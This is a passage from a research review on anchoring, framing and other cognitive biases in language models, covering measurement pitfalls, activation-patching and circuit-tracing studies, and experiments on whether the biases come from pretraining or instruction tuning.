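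The estimates in the last two rows are too imprecise to show that the two models differ. They suggest that Qwen3-8B copies the anchor almost completely and gpt-oss-120b ignores it, but both intervals include 0, and the one for gpt-oss-120b extends almost to 1. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the standard error of their difference is about 0.8, nearly as large as the difference (0.91). The negative index for Qwen3-8B with the reliable source is another reason for caution, because it would be odd for a model to copy numbers from a random generator and move away from those given by a trusted source.

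An average over 50 questions can be this noisy because the main round used a single answer per prompt and some answers were probably wild guesses. Suppose that on one question Qwen3-8B's estimate happens to be 1,000 times as high in one call as in the other. That question's index is

ln(1,000) / ln(2.25) ≈ 8.5

and it alone raises the average over 50 questions by 0.17. A median, or several answers per prompt, would reduce the problem. Owusu and Feldman's log-probabilities avoid it, and their slot-machine test is better evidence that anchors move small models.

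The hindsight effect, like the sunk cost effect, went in the opposite direction from the one seen in people. People who learn how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Jhang told the model an outcome, asked it to set that aside, and then asked what probability it would have given beforehand. GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash gave probabilities 2 to 4 points lower than when they weren't told the outcome. They may have overcorrected, but Jhang also considers the wording of the request and the models' familiarity with the published items as possible causes.

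The preprint later tests framing on problems with a computable answer. Each problem gives either the success rates or the matching failure rates of two groups, and asks for the combined chance of success. When four models, including Qwen3-8B and a Nemotron model with 120 billion parameters, answered directly, their answers to the two versions differed by 9.2 points on average. The gap vanished when the prompt asked for the arithmetic. The failure version requires an extra subtraction, so calculation errors may account for much of the gap.

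The study is a single-author preprint that no other group has repeated yet. Jhang wrote many of the items and departed from the plan in places. For example, Jhang kept 359 answers from GPT-6.1 Sol after a file error interrupted the session, and collected part of the Gemini data after the planned period ended. Jhang discloses these departures in the preprint, which is more than most of this literature offers, but readers still have to trust one person's handling of a complicated project.

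### Why a test can miss anchoring

Known answers are the simplest reason. In the pilot, GPT-6.1 Sol gave the true value without an anchor 80 percent of the time and Sonnet 5.5 did so 70 percent of the time. Jhang therefore dropped the formal anchoring tests for GPT-6.1 Sol and for both settings of Gemini. Now suppose a model knows 70 percent of the answers and no random number can move it on those. On the other 30 percent it anchors as strongly as Tversky and Kahneman's subjects did, with a logarithmic index of 0.31. The average index is then

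0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.31 ≈ 0.09

which is below the smallest effect of interest. An anchoring effect of human size, confined to what the model doesn't know, would count as negligible.

The anchors were also mild. The high number was 2.25 times the low one, whereas the wheel of fortune's two numbers, 10 and 65, differed by a factor of 6.5. When a model's estimate is uncertain, a number that is 50 percent too high may still be plausible, so the test is weak evidence of how models respond to absurd anchors. Mild anchors also magnify noise, because the index divides by the distance between them. If a model's estimate varies randomly by 10 percent, the index changes by 0.12 with Jhang's anchors, but only by 0.05 with anchors as far apart as the wheel's.

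A nonsignificant test may mean that the effect is small or that the data are poor. In the formal tests, neither Sonnet 5.5 nor gpt-oss-120b showed significant anchoring to a random number. For Sonnet 5.5, the whole interval lies between −0.10 and 0.10, which is decent evidence that any average effect on these questions is small. For gpt-oss-120b, the data are compatible with almost any effect. Jhang does not claim equivalence for any of the results. A significant effect can also be small. The interval for Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort excludes 0, but its index of 0.03 means that the high anchor raised its estimates by only about 3 percent relative to the low one.

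### What can go wrong when someone repeats a test

*Memorised items.* A stored fact can hide an effect, as the African question shows. The experiment itself may also be in a model's training data, and the model could then reproduce either the well-known human answer or the one textbooks call rational. New items reduce this risk but don't remove it if they keep a recognisable structure, as variants of the disease problem do.

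*Sampling temperature.* The program that picks each token usually has a setting called the temperature, T, which changes the model's probabilities before the draw:

P_T(token) ∝ P(token)^(1/T)

At a temperature of 1 the probabilities stay as they are, and as T approaches 0 the most probable token always wins. *CogBias* (2026), a benchmark of cognitive biases, uses temperature 0 to make its results reproducible, and Malberg and colleagues used it too. This makes the printed answers repeatable but can distort the size of an effect. Say a model chooses between two budgets, and an anchor lowers the probability of the smaller one from 0.55 to 0.45. At temperature 0 the choice flips completely, although only a tenth of the probability has moved. If the anchor lowers it from 0.95 to 0.55, the choice stays the same, although four tenths have moved. Repeated runs at a higher temperature, or the log-probabilities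 themselves, would show both shifts at their true size. (Retraining a model with a different random seed adds yet another source of variation, which Itzhak and colleagues measured.)

A company can change a hosted model, or the instructions around it, without changing its name. Jhang had planned to record a fingerprint of OpenAI's catalogue entry for GPT-6.1 Sol. On October 24, the entry alternated between two versions within minutes, and neither matched the fingerprint from the plan. The differences included parts of the built-in instructions and the amount of text the model could take in (500,000 tokens versus 272,000). Jhang didn't test whether the answers differed, and can't tell from the log which version served a given call. The program that sends the prompts had also updated itself just before the first night of data collection. A failed replication on a hosted model may therefore have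 tested a different system. Researchers can avoid this with open models such as Qwen3-8B by keeping a copy of the exact file.

Making a model choose from fixed options can hide or exaggerate an effect. Malberg's anchoring test offers allocations in steps of ten percentage points, so a shift from 51 to 54 percent would not show up, while one from 54 to 56 would look like ten points. Models also tend to favour options in certain positions, so the researchers reversed the order in half of the tests. Leaving out a middle option can matter even more. In Zhang and colleagues' advice study, nearly all the changes were into or out of "uncertain". A yes-or-no question could have hidden most of that effect or exaggerated it, depending on which answer the model gave instead of "uncertain". Free text avoids this problem, but someone then has to decide what the model chose. Knipper and colleagues used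 a program that looks for the wording of each option and for approving or disapproving words nearby, but this method can misread a hedged answer.

*Unreported null results.* If none of 45 effects were real, tests at the usual 5 percent level would still produce about two false positives. The chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 0.90

if the tests were independent. A researcher who tries many biases, models and wordings and writes up only those that worked can therefore publish a convincing effect that isn't there. Some papers do report their failures, as the smartwatch study did for three of its five models. But nobody can tell from the published record how many tests found nothing and stayed in a drawer. Jhang's preprint lists all 120 planned comparisons, including the 34 formal tests that confirmed nothing, so later researchers can include those results when they estimate how common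 these effects are.

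## Where inside the model does an anchor act?

Comparing a model's answers across prompts can show that an anchor changes them, but not how. To investigate this, researchers either delete parts of the prompt and measure what each part contributed, or change values inside the network while it runs. Deleting text is simpler, but it can only show which words affect the answer.

### Dividing the effect among parts of the prompt

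In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo splits each prompt into four fields: a scene (such as a spinner stopping), the anchor, a comparison with the anchor, and the question. The Banzhaf value, a measure from voting theory, gives the average contribution of one field. In a simpler example with made-up numbers, the prompt has only two fields, the anchor 65 and a question, and the quantity measured is the log-probability of the answer "65%".

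| Fields in the prompt | Log-probability of "65%" |
|---|---|
| Neither | −6 |
| Anchor only | −3 |
| Question only | −5 |
| Both | −3 |

Adding the anchor raises the log-probability by 3 when the question is missing and by 2 when it is present. The anchor's Banzhaf value is the average:

½ · (3 + 2) = 2.5

The anchor makes this answer roughly 12 times as likely, since e^2.5 is about 12. With four fields, the average covers the eight possible combinations of the other three.

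Valencia-Clavijo computed the anchor's Banzhaf value for every whole-number answer from 0% to 100%, averaged the 101 results, and compared the averages for a high and a low anchor. In GPT-Neo-125M, the high anchor raised the expected answer in all ten tests, by 4 to 11 percentage points, but its average Banzhaf value was lower than the low anchor's in eight of them. These results are compatible because the average gives "3%" the same weight as "65%", so it measures whether an anchor makes percentages in general more likely, not whether it favours high ones.

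Some of the shortened prompts are also very unnatural. When the anchor is the only field, the prompt reads "65. 65?", and a model's response to that may reveal little about how it handles a normal question. Valencia-Clavijo does not claim that the method identifies a mechanism inside the model.

### Swapping values inside the network

A transformer processes text in a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B). At each layer it computes lists of numbers, called activations, for every token. Each layer contains several attention heads and a feed-forward network, or MLP, which processes each token separately. Activation patching replaces some activations during one run with activations saved from another.

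*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates activation patching with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researchers save the activations from the Eiffel Tower prompt, then run the Colosseum prompt while replacing one component's activations with the saved ones. If the model now answers "Paris", that component matters for telling the two landmarks apart.

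The same procedure works for an anchor:

1. Run the prompt without the anchor and save the activations.
2. Run the prompt with the anchor and record the answer.
3. Run the anchored prompt again, overwriting one component with its saved values.
4. Repeat this for each component and see which swaps restore the unanchored answer.

Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.60 without the anchor and 0.40 with it. A swap that raises the probability to 0.55 restores 0.15 of the lost 0.20, or 75 percent.

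The direction of the swap can change the result, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Suppose two components both pass the anchor on, and either one is enough to shift the answer. If only one is restored to its unanchored value in an anchored run, the other still shifts the answer, so neither component seems to matter when tested alone. Copying either component's anchored value into an unanchored run would shift the answer, so this direction would reveal both. In either direction, patching finds only the components that respond to the difference between the two chosen prompts.

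### The SynAnchors questions

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, by Huang, Bie and colleagues, presents SynAnchors, a dataset of 100 questions. DeepSeek-R1 generated candidate questions, and people kept those that models were unlikely to have memorised and that had a checkable or generally accepted answer.

In 60 of the questions, called "semantic", the model first judges whether, for example, Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then estimates the number. In the other 40, called "numerical", an unrelated number comes before the question. For example, a mention of 514 notifications on a phone comes before a question about how many centimetres the Eiffel Tower shrinks in winter.

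Huang and colleagues asked each semantic question 100 times with a high anchor and 100 times with a low one. They calculated the anchoring index from the median answers and dropped its sign. A question counted as anchored if the index was above 0.4 and the difference was statistically significant. For numerical questions, they compared 100 pairs of answers with and without the anchor:

relative error = mean of |answer with anchor − answer without| / answer without

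Here the threshold was 0.2, again with a significance test. If a model answers 10 without the anchor, answers of 13 and 7 with it both give a relative error of 0.3. Neither measure shows whether the answer moved toward the anchor. The relative error also includes chance variation between runs.

| Model | Semantic index | Semantic questions anchored (%) | Numerical error | Numerical questions anchored (%) | All questions anchored (%) |
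|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tiny* | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.50 | 50.0 | 0.54 | 61.1 | 60.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 47.7 | 0.62 | 67.5 | 57.1 |
| *Light* | | | | | |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.59 | 58.6 | 0.30 | 36.8 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 43.3 | 0.23 | 35.0 | 40.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.61 | 63.0 | 0.23 | 34.2 | 51.1 |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.39 | 38.5 | 0.33 | 45.0 | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 38.3 | 0.27 | 29.0 | 34.7 |
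| *Large* | | | | | |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48.3 | 0.16 | 20.0 | 37.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 36.7 | 0.11 | 12.8 | 27.3 |
| *Reasoning* | | | | | |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.32 | 33.3 | 0.08 | 5.0 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 31.7 | 0.11 | 15.0 | 25.0 |

The reasoning models had the lowest shares, but DeepSeek-R1 beat GPT-4o by only about two percentage points. The figures for some small models rest on few questions because many of their answers were unusable. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the percentages imply that only two of the 60 semantic questions counted.

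In the large and reasoning models, most of the anchoring occurred on semantic questions. The anchors in those questions were between half and twice the true value, so following them was not clearly a mistake. The unrelated numbers affected these models on only 5 to 20 percent of questions.

### Early layers in one Llama model

Huang and colleagues used activation patching to find where the anchor acts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested ten questions that had already shown anchoring, six semantic and four numerical. They added random noise to the model's representation of key words in the anchored prompt, including the anchor and the subject of the question. They then restored the original activations one token and one layer at a time, and measured how far the answer probabilities returned to their values before the noise was added. They did not compare prompts with and without an anchor.

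On semantic questions, restoring the anchor or the words "higher" and "lower" helped, but only before the middle layers. These tokens mattered no more than the subject of the final question, and the model's own first answer ("higher" or "lower") hardly mattered. On numerical questions, the anchor's tokens had a weaker effect, which rarely extended to the later layers. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow and happens mainly while the model is combining neighbouring tokens into meaningful units.

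The method's results are open to doubt because they can depend on how the prompt is altered. Zhang and Nanda repeated an experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL and found a clear peak around layer 16 when they damaged the prompt with noise. The peak almost disappeared when they instead replaced the key words with similar ones. They suspect that noise puts the network into states that ordinary text never produces.

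An effect that fades after the early layers may also indicate only the layer at which the information leaves the anchor's position. Once attention has copied the number to later tokens, restoring the activations at the original token no longer helps, even if the model keeps using the number at those later tokens in every remaining layer.

One remedy that Huang and colleagues tried, DoLa, bears on this question because it should weaken effects that arise in early layers. It chooses output tokens by contrasting the model's final prediction with the prediction from an earlier layer. Huang and colleagues also tried a warning to think carefully, background facts, a second attempt, fine-tuning on unbiased conversations, and "Anti-DP", which asks the model to set its own criteria for an answer before reconsidering. The table gives the share of all questions that still showed anchoring.

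| Remedy | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 40.0 |
| Warning to think carefully | 36.8 | 43.0 |
| Background facts | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| Second attempt | 38.4 | 48.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 33.3 | 37.0 |
| DoLa, low layers | 37.5 | 40.0 |
| DoLa, high layers | 38.5 | 38.0 |
| Anti-DP | 24.7 | 40.8 |

DoLa made little difference overall, which is weak evidence against a purely shallow effect. Anti-DP cut the share of anchored semantic questions in Llama from 38 to 19 percent, but raised the share of anchored numerical questions in Qwen from 35 to 50 percent. The fine-tuning row understates any benefit, because the questions used for training kept their original results.

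Huang and colleagues consider reasoning the most promising remedy. In DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought, the anchor came up less often on questions that showed little anchoring, and they infer that other information had diluted the anchor. But a model may mention a number more often because it is relying on that number. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), longer deliberation did not reduce anchoring. Telling models to restate every number in the prompt reduced it slightly on all five test items, though the change fell just short of significance (p = 0.057). If mentioning the anchor caused the bias, that instruction should have increased it.

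### Tracing the connections

In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) looked for which connections between a model's components carry an anchor's effect. They turned 100 questions from the same database as the earlier slot-machine test into multiple-choice items with nine lettered options, including the right answer, the low anchor and the high anchor. The anchored prompt starts with the slot-machine sentence, and the control replaces the number in that sentence with a string of X's of the same token length. This fixes a weakness of Owusu and Feldman's earlier test, whose control had no extra sentence.

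The answers of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and their instruction-tuned versions moved toward the low anchor on 75 to 98 of the 100 questions, depending on the model, and toward the high anchor on 65 to 95. The number of answer options affects this result. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed the expected shift in both directions on 66 percent of questions with nine options, but on only 2 percent with two.

To trace the effect, Owusu and colleagues needed a single number to explain. They used logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

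m = logit(correct option) − logit(anchor option)

If m is 2, the correct option is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the anchor option. The anchor lowered m on average in every model, by amounts ranging from 0.12 for low anchors in Llama's base model to 7.10 for high anchors in Qwen's instruction-tuned model. The smallest drop reduces the odds of the correct option against the anchor option by about a tenth, and the largest divides them by about 1,200.

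Questions with a larger drop in m tended to show a larger shift in the expected answer, but the correlation ranged from 0.18 to 0.75. It was lowest for high anchors in Llama's instruction-tuned model, so the pathways found in that case may explain little of the shift in the model's estimates.

Testing each connection separately would take too long, so Owusu and colleagues estimated the effect of each swap. They multiplied the difference in a connection's value between the two prompts by the sensitivity of m to that value, averaging the sensitivity over several steps between the prompts. They ranked the connections by this estimate and tested the top-ranked ones together. In this test, the chosen connections kept their values from the control prompt and everything else received values from the anchored prompt:

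recovery = (m with the chosen connections − m fully anchored) / (m in the control − m fully anchored)

If m is 3 in the control, 1 when fully anchored and 2.6 in the test, the chosen connections recover 1.6 of the 2-point difference, a fraction of 0.8. Owusu and colleagues repeated this with between 0.1 and 100 percent of the connections and summarised the results as the area under the curve. They did the same for whole components, such as attention heads.

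| Model | Recovery by components (low / high anchor) | Recovery by connections (low / high anchor) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 / 0.66 | 0.97 / 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.65 / 0.63 | 0.96 / 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71 / 0.63 | 0.94 / 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.66 / 0.60 | 0.92 / 0.95 |

Randomly chosen connections mostly had a summary score of about 0.25, the minimum. Ranked connections score high partly because the summary score covers circuits of every size. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the summary score is 0.92, but the top 5 percent of connections recovered only 0.41 of the difference for low anchors. Still, a small part of the network accounts for much of the change in m, and individual connections describe it better than whole "biased" components do.

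Between 68 and 80 percent of the top connections ran from one attention component to another. Attention must play some role, because only attention can move information from the anchor's position to the answer's. Connections between attention and MLPs were several times more common among the top 5 percent than in the whole network, so the MLPs probably also process the number along the way.

Low and high anchors acted through largely the same connections. About two thirds of the top 5 percent for one were also in the top 5 percent for the other, compared with the one in twenty expected by chance. Rankings of connections based on low anchors worked almost as well for high anchors, and vice versa, with summary scores of 0.93 to 0.98. A model therefore doesn't seem to have separate mechanisms for raising and lowering its estimates.

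The base and instruction-tuned versions of a model shared nearly as many top connections, about 65 percent, but connections transferred less reliably from one version to the other. For low anchors, Qwen's base model recovered 0.92 of the difference with its own top 5 percent of connections and 0.29 with those of the instruction-tuned version. When the instruction-tuned version used the base model's connections, recovery was 1.86, so the correct option ended up further ahead than in the control. Transfer was generally better for high anchors. Instruction tuning seems to keep much of the pathway but change which connections matter most.

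*Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) describes a similar difference in a simpler task. Repeating a word makes a model more likely to produce it again. Disabling the ten attention heads most associated with this effect weakened it in base Llama and Qwen models but changed little in their instruction-tuned versions.

### How deep is the effect?

The two patching studies had similar results on the one model they both tested, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Owusu and colleagues also found that its most important connections start in the earlier layers, with a sharp drop after the middle. But in both Qwen models, the important connections start mostly in the middle and later layers. The claim that anchoring is shallow may therefore hold for this Llama model but not for Qwen2.5.

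*The Readout Shortcut* (2026) provides further evidence that the two families handle numbers differently. It examines small models that copy a wrong number placed after their own reasoning. The circuit responsible for the copying was spread out in Qwen and more concentrated in Llama. In both, copying depended heavily on whether the surrounding text made the number look like an answer.

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports a later peak. Across five families of instruction-tuned models, the internal signal for seven biases caused by cues in the prompt was strongest between 55 and 74 percent of the way through the network, or roughly layers 18 to 24 in a 32-layer model. Part of the disagreement with the Llama finding may come from measuring different stages of the same process, since a signal can leave the anchor's token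 early and have its strongest effect on the answer later.

### Why a location does not reveal a cause

Patching tests a network after training, so it can't show what kind of training text produced a pathway. A pathway that carries numbers from the prompt to the answer could come from text in which people anchor, or equally from ordinary text in which copying an earlier number is usually right, such as a calculation or a summary, and it would look the same in either case.

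Finding attention heads that help carry the slot machine's number to the answer doesn't show that the causal mask causes anchoring either. A transformer without the mask, in which tokens could also draw on later text, would still need attention to carry the number there.

The comparison between base and instruction-tuned models comes closest to showing where anchoring comes from. The base models already anchored, and their most important connections overlapped heavily with those of the tuned versions, so the later training probably didn't create the effect from nothing. But the comparison doesn't show whether the effect came from the pretraining text, the architecture or both.

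Knowing where an anchor acts in a model may not even show where to intervene. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), researchers located facts in a model by patching and then tried to edit them. After accounting for which layer was edited, the patching results explained at most another 3.2 percent of the variation in editing success. Finding the cause of anchoring requires a different kind of experiment, in which researchers change the training data, the architecture or the tuning while holding everything else fixed.

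## Do the biases come from pretraining or from instruction tuning?

The data hypothesis is that language models learn these biases from the text they train on. *CogBias* gives a typical version, in which models pick up the biases that pervade human writing. This is plausible but vague, because models could learn a bias from text in several ways that lead to different predictions.

Pretraining could cause these biases most directly through biased judgments in the training text. A model that learned from such judgments should be biased in the same direction as people on new questions. The reversed effects in earlier tests, such as the models' aversion to sunk costs, are evidence against this as a general explanation.

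The size of an effect is harder to interpret. The essay *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) notes that models often show human biases in exaggerated form, but this could happen even if a model copied human judgment perfectly. Suppose a model gave the safe option in the disease problem the same probabilities as people do, 72 percent under the gain wording and 22 percent under the loss wording. If the program always picked the most probable answer, the model would choose the safe option every time under the gain wording and never under the loss wording.

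Training data also includes descriptions of the classic experiments. If the biases come from these descriptions, they should be strongest on famous problems and weaker on unfamiliar ones. A model could also learn the textbook answer from them and show no bias. Memorising the experiments can't easily explain why small models anchored on the SynAnchors questions, which people selected because models were unlikely to have memorised them.

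Anchoring could even come from text in which nobody anchors, because a number next to a question is usually relevant to the answer. A model that learns this should rely on nearby numbers most when it knows little else, and less when the prompt identifies them as random. That fits how gpt-oss-120B nearly copied anchors when estimating invented quantities, and how GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 responded to a number's stated source. Framing effects may arise similarly, since people who mention the chance of failure are often worried about it.

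Instruction data is text too, so any of these lessons could come from pretraining, from instruction tuning or from both.

### Stronger biases after tuning

Early evidence pointed to instruction tuning. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared base models with their tuned versions on three biases related to the ones in this report.

The decoy effect is a change of preference caused by adding an option that nobody should want. For example, a buyer might choose between a $130 phone with a quality rating of 40 and a $350 phone with a rating of 60. Adding a $438 phone that is also rated 60 should make no difference, because the second phone is equally good and cheaper. Yet people tend to choose the second phone more often when the third is there.

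The certainty effect is an excessive preference for a sure thing. Many people prefer a 20 percent chance of $4,000 to a 25 percent chance of $3,000, but prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80 percent chance of $4,000. The second choice multiplies both chances by four, so a person with consistent preferences over risks should choose the same prize both times.

Belief bias means judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. "All diamonds are gems, and some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow from the premises. The control version of each argument replaces the names of real things with made-up words.

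The score is the share of treatment prompts on which a model gives the target answer, minus the share of control prompts on which it does. A model that gives the target answer 90 percent of the time with a decoy and 70 percent without one scores 0.20. For belief bias, the target is the logically correct answer, and the treatment prompts are arguments where belief and logic agree.

| Model | Decoy, dearer target | Decoy, cheaper target | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
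|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (base) | −0.15 | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| davinci-002 | −0.13 | −0.08 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| davinci-003 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 (base) | 0.02 | −0.15 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | −0.18 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral (base) | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 0.24 | −0.03 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Excluding davinci-003, which also had RLHF, there are 15 comparisons between a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The tuned version scored higher in 14 of them, although four of those differences were not significant. The exception was Flan-T5 when the decoy's target was the more expensive product. Flan-T5 chose that product almost every time even without a decoy, so adding one could only lower its score.

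A base model's low bias score doesn't necessarily mean it judges well. GPT-3's base model chose the last option in the decoy test almost every time, whatever the options were. A model has to process the question before a decoy or a guaranteed outcome can sway it, and instruction tuning teaches models to answer questions. Among the GPT-3 versions, those that were more accurate on the logic problems also showed more belief bias. The belief scores are also flawed because a model that reasons better about diamonds than about made-up words would score above zero without being swayed by belief.

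Itzhak and colleagues also tested whether base models scored low only because they had trouble with the format, by adding unrelated examples to the prompt, such as a choice between a white and a black shirt. Most base models' scores stayed low, but base Mistral's certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as Mistral-Instruct's score without examples. In this case, adding examples to the prompt brought out a bias that had seemed to come from tuning.

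Tuning doesn't always strengthen biases either. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* cites earlier work by Hagendorff and colleagues in which intuitive errors made by older GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT.

### Swapping the instruction data

Comparing a base model with its tuned version can't separate a bias that tuning creates from one that it brings out. For *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak and colleagues designed an experiment called cross-tuning to separate the two. They used OLMo-7B and T5-11B, two base models with published training data and recipes. OLMo's developers had tuned it on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations, and T5's had tuned it on Flan, which contains more than 1,000 kinds of language task. The tuned models also differed in their biases, with OLMo scoring −0.13 on the certainty effect and T5 scoring 0.17.

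Itzhak and colleagues tuned each base model on each dataset. If biases come from the instruction data, models tuned on Flan should have similar biases whichever base they started from. If biases come from pretraining, models with the same base should have similar biases whichever dataset they were tuned on.

They repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which gave twelve models. The seed sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of the new parameters. They scored every model on 32 biases, the 30 from Malberg's benchmark plus the certainty effect and belief bias.

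Changing only the random seed could change a bias considerably. When OLMo was tuned on Tulu-2 with three different seeds, the scores for status quo bias were −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27, and those for negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news too much weight, were −0.03, −0.68 and 0.10. Even the certainty effect ranged from −0.15 to 0.16. Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, stayed between 45 and 46 percent. Models with nearly the same MMLU accuracy can therefore have quite different biases because of chance in training. This weakens the evidence from *Instructed to Bias*, which compared each base model with single tuned versions.

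Averaging over seeds reduces this noise. The table shows the framing scores, along with those of the original models that the developers tuned.

| Base model and instruction data | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean | Developers' model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, Tulu-2 | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| OLMo, Flan | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.47 | – |
| T5, Flan | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
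| T5, Tulu-2 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.13 | – |

Switching the instruction data changed the mean by 0.05 or less, while switching the base model changed it by nearly 0.4, as the pretraining explanation predicts. The experiment provides less evidence about confirmation bias, because all four means were between −0.07 and 0.04, and Itzhak and colleagues treat scores within 0.088 of zero as neutral. OLMo's mean anchoring scores were also in that range, though T5's were higher with either dataset.

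To compare all 32 biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues represented each model as a bias vector, which is simply its list of 32 scores. Two models are close if their scores are similar across the list. The researchers then grouped the models by base model or by instruction data and measured how well each grouping fitted, using the silhouette score:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

For each model, a is its average distance to the others in its group, and b is its average distance to the models in the other group. The final score is the average over all models. It is near 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and near 0 when they overlap. Itzhak and colleagues also used longer vectors, with a separate score for each of 200 scenarios per bias, and ran K-means, an algorithm that forms groups without knowing how the models were trained.

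| Grouping | Silhouette, 32 bias scores | Silhouette, 6,000 scenario scores |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| K-means | 0.104 | 0.052 |

Grouping by base model fitted both kinds of vector better than grouping by instruction data, and at least as well as the groups that K-means found. It was significantly better than chance for both kinds. Grouping by instruction data was significant only for the longer vectors, so the instruction data had some effect too. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining and that tuning adjusts them.

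The two papers are compatible because they measure different things. *Instructed to Bias* measures how strong a few biases are before and after tuning, while the cross-tuning experiment clusters tuned models by how similar their biases are. A base model could have latent biases that hardly show in its answers until tuning brings them out or strengthens them. Base Mistral's response to a few examples fits this account. The clusters don't show latent bias directly, because they come from comparing tuned models with one another.

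### How far do the clusters support pretraining?

A silhouette score of 0.104 is low. Models with the same base were 1.18 apart on average, compared with 1.33 for models with different bases, so sharing a base made two models only about 11 percent closer. Sharing instruction data made them about 4 percent closer. Pretraining therefore had the larger effect, but most of the distance between models remained even when they shared a base.

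T5 is also larger than OLMo, and its encoder reads the prompt without a causal mask, so any difference in their biases could come from size or architecture rather than training text.

The tuning method may also have favoured the base model. To save computing, Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights in place and learns a correction for each matrix W of weights:

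W_new = W + s · B · A

Here s is a fixed scale, and B and A are thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. A correction of rank 64 uses a B with 64 columns and an A with 64 rows, together about 0.5 million numbers, or 3 percent as many. At rank 512, the highest that Itzhak and colleagues tried, the figure is 25 percent. They also reduced Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. A smaller correction trained on less data may leave more of the base model's behaviour in place than ordinary tuning would.

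Their models achieved at least 85 percent of the original models' improvement on MMLU, but matched them less well on bias. Across the biases, average scores over three seeds correlated with those of the developers' models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. The mismatch matters for framing, where the developers' versions of OLMo and T5 scored 0.35 and 0.44. With full tuning, the large gap between the two base models therefore disappears and even reverses slightly.

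*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) also suggests that the amount of tuning matters. It reports that reward models built on Llama and Gemma began with different value leanings. Training on more preference data narrowed the gap, but the source of the data made little difference.

Itzhak and colleagues addressed some of these problems with six models that other teams had built from Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. The teams had fully fine-tuned each model on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. The silhouette score, calculated from the scenario scores, was 0.096 when the models were grouped by base model, 0.014 when grouped by instruction data and −0.001 when grouped at random. This result can't be due to LoRA, because the models were fully fine-tuned. It is also harder to attribute to architecture, because Llama-2 and Mistral are similar in size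 and both use a causal mask.

But six models are too few for a test based on shuffling the labels to reach the usual 5 percent significance level. There are only ten ways to divide them into two groups of three, so even if the division by base model fits best, a random division will match it one time in ten. The models also came from different developers with different training recipes, and no run was repeated with a different random seed.

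Neither experiment varied only the pretraining text, so "pretraining" in the conclusion refers to the whole base model, including its architecture, size and training method. Even much stronger clustering would not show whether the models learned the biases from biased judgments, from accounts of experiments or from text in which the numbers are usually relevant.

### Following biases through training

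Some developers now release checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. Most of the 2026 work on these checkpoints concerns sycophancy and other responses to suggestions, so it is only indirect evidence about anchoring and framing.

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* supports the view that tuning matters most. The researchers counted how often a misleading cue changed a model's correct answer to the wrong answer the cue suggested. This happened on 11 prompts with base Llama-3.1-8B and on about 5,950 with its tuned version. The base versions of Gemma, Mistral and OLMo-2 also rarely followed the cues. Among questions OLMo-2 could answer correctly without the cue, the rate rose from 5.3 to 57.7 percent after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example responses.

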